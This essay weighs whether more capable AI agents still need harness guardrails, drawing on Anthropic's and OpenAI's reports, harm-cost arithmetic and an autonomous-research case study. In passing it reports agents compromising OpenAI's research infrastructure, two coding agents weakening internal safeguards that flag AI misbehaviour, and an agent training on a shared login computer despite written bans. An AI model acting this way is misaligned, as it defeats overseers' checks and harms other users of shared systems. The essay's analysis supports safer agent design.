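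Anthropic kept its limits on dangerous actions and made at least one of them stricter. *Agent Harness Design* still recommends that harnesses ask users to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company describes moving access credentials out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Leaving them there with narrow permissions would have relied on the model not finding a harmful use for them, which becomes riskier as models improve. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who spoke with Claude Code's developers, people still review critical changes to the product, although automated review increasingly covers its "outer layers".

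So the developers who make the best case for the first two premises don't fully accept the conclusion, and they don't expect harness work to disappear. Anthropic adjusts its harness before each release because each model behaves a little differently. Opus 4.7, for example, was much wordier than its predecessor.

### Longer tasks and wider access

The opposing argument is that users give better models longer tasks. If they always assign tasks so long that the agent completes only half of them, half will fail however good the model becomes.

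The expected cost of harmful actions is N × q × C, where N is the number of runs, q is the chance of a harmful action in a run and C is its average cost. A better model lowers q, but it also encourages users to run agents more often and on tasks where mistakes do more damage, which raises N and C. In OpenAI's research department, median agent use, measured in output tokens, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Even if harmful actions per token had fallen tenfold over those months, the median researcher's agents would have taken 5.6 times as many harmful actions.

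A mistake can do more harm when an agent has more access. An airline agent that misreads a date can wrongly refund one ticket. If the airline trusts a better agent to edit the refund software, a similar misreading could affect every customer until somebody notices.

A low q also does not rule out an action. If an agent takes a particular harmful action in one run in 100,000, an operator with 200,000 runs has about an 86% chance of seeing it at least once. A correctly coded limit on every route to that action would reduce the chance to zero.

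OpenAI's recent history fits this argument. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company shut down part of its training system in July after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the system with significant new restrictions. In August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In October, it disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, which an agent can do only if it is fairly capable and has access to the safeguards.

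If an operator gives a better model the same tasks and access as before, a lower q reduces risk and nothing offsets that reduction, so risk does not always rise with capability.

### Completing the task and preventing harm

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by separating guardrails by purpose. Context resets, sprints and most evaluators are meant to get more tasks finished, so a developer can compare completion rates with and without them and remove them when they no longer help enough to justify keeping them. A credential store outside the sandbox is meant to make certain kinds of harm impossible, which completion rates can't measure.

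As models improve, a guardrail that limits harm may start to lower the completion rate, because it blocks fewer mistakes but may still block some legitimate actions. Someone who judged it by completion rate alone would remove it, even if it was still preventing rare but serious damage.

Limits on harm needn't be permanent either. A limit that costs $2 per run in delays and blocked work, and prevents a $100,000 mistake, is worth keeping if the agent would otherwise make that mistake more than once in 50,000 runs. A better model might make it less often than that. But many coded limits cost far less than $2 per run, so the mistake would have to be even rarer before removing them made sense.

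Better models can also make more use of checks. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes an 11-day run in which Opus 5, with some human steering, rewrote the code of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Earlier models had failed at this task. The newsletter credits the large test suites of Bun and Node.js, a similar tool, which let the model check its work throughout. Earlier models presumably had those tests too, so the improvement probably came from the model, but an 11-day rewrite would still be hard to trust without tests.

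### Unaided work at OpenAI

The best current figures on unaided work come from a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human intervention, March | October |
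|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These estimates come from ordinary work rather than a fixed test. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably need. It updated the method for November. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the rise could come from better choices about which tasks to hand over.

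If OpenAI still leaves out uncertain outcomes, the figures probably favour work that is easy to check. A classifier can also label a silent failure as a success. "Unaided" means only that no person stepped in. The figures don't separate runs with software checks from runs without them, so they can't show whether agents still need those checks.

They do support the first premise, since success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But the share that failed or needed help fell only from 77% to 54%, so a researcher who delegated 1.43 times as many of these tasks in October as in March would have had just as many fail or need help. Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than that, with agents' daily running time rising elevenfold to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time isn't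 a count of tasks, but the number of failures has very likely gone up.

More output also means more checking. In October, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

### Ten weeks of autonomous research

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) is a case study in which one agent designed an image recognition model over about ten weeks and 150 training jobs. In each cycle, the agent read its research log, proposed one change, edited the code or settings and submitted a training job. When the job finished, a script prompted the agent again. The agent kept the change if accuracy had improved and undid it otherwise.

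On a small benchmark, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, with about four-fifths of the gain coming from the agent's first change. On ImageNet, a much larger one, eighteen attempts added only 0.26 points. The researchers had to fix several problems along the way:

| Problem | Fix | Main purpose of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended its turn after submitting a job and never read the result | An instruction to wait, and a script that prompts it when the job ends | Completion |
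| It mistook queued jobs for running ones and interpreted results that didn't exist | A tool that returns only "queued", "running" or "finished" | Completion |
| Its log grew too long for it to use well | A short summary that the agent rewrites periodically | Completion |
| It kept settings from the small benchmark that hurt accuracy on a larger one | An instruction to tune them again | Completion |
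| It tried to train models on the cluster's shared login computer | A script that refuses training commands there | Preventing harm |

A better model might well make the first four fixes unnecessary. The last is different because the written instructions already banned training on the login computer, and the agent tried it anyway. A better model would probably obey more often, but the script adds very little overhead and protects everyone else who uses the machine.

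The study also contains evidence against checks. Keeping only changes that raised accuracy prevented steps backwards, but it also stopped the agent from combining two changes that failed separately. In one stretch, only 6 of 29 attempts helped. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, allowed more changes to the code and rewrote its instructions. When the agent got stuck again later, it wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another small variation.

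Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's capability. Their evidence shows that the workflow mattered, but they can't compare the two effects because they didn't test a stronger or weaker model in the same workflow. The study also covered only one run, which the researchers supervised for one to two hours a day during active phases.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

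Measuring how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model rather than the harness is an open problem, according to Chen and colleagues. To test whether better models make a guardrail unnecessary, researchers would have to run several successive models on the same long tasks without that guardrail, keeping the rest of the harness the same. If the guardrail is meant to limit harm, they would run the tasks in a simulation, and the harness would record forbidden actions instead of blocking them.

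If removing an evaluator lowered the oldest model's task success by 15 points but didn't affect the newest model's, the argument for dropping the evaluator would be right, at least for those tasks. It would be wrong if the newest model also lost 15 points. Researchers would need to count harmful actions separately, since these could continue even if removing the evaluator no longer affected task success. They could then repeat the test, giving newer models longer tasks to match how people use them.

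The closest evidence comes from Hong and colleagues' airline tasks, where GPT-4o gained more from enforcement than GPT-5 did. This is consistent with the argument, but two models and 50 short tasks are too few to confirm it.

The experiment is affordable if it measures task success. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 400 runs with the guardrail and 400 without it. At $124 per run, the price of the music program, those runs would cost about $100,000 per model. Rare harm is much harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a model makes a $100,000 mistake less than once in 50,000 runs would take about 150,000 runs without such a mistake. Those runs would cost $18.6 million, and the developer would probably release another model before they finished.
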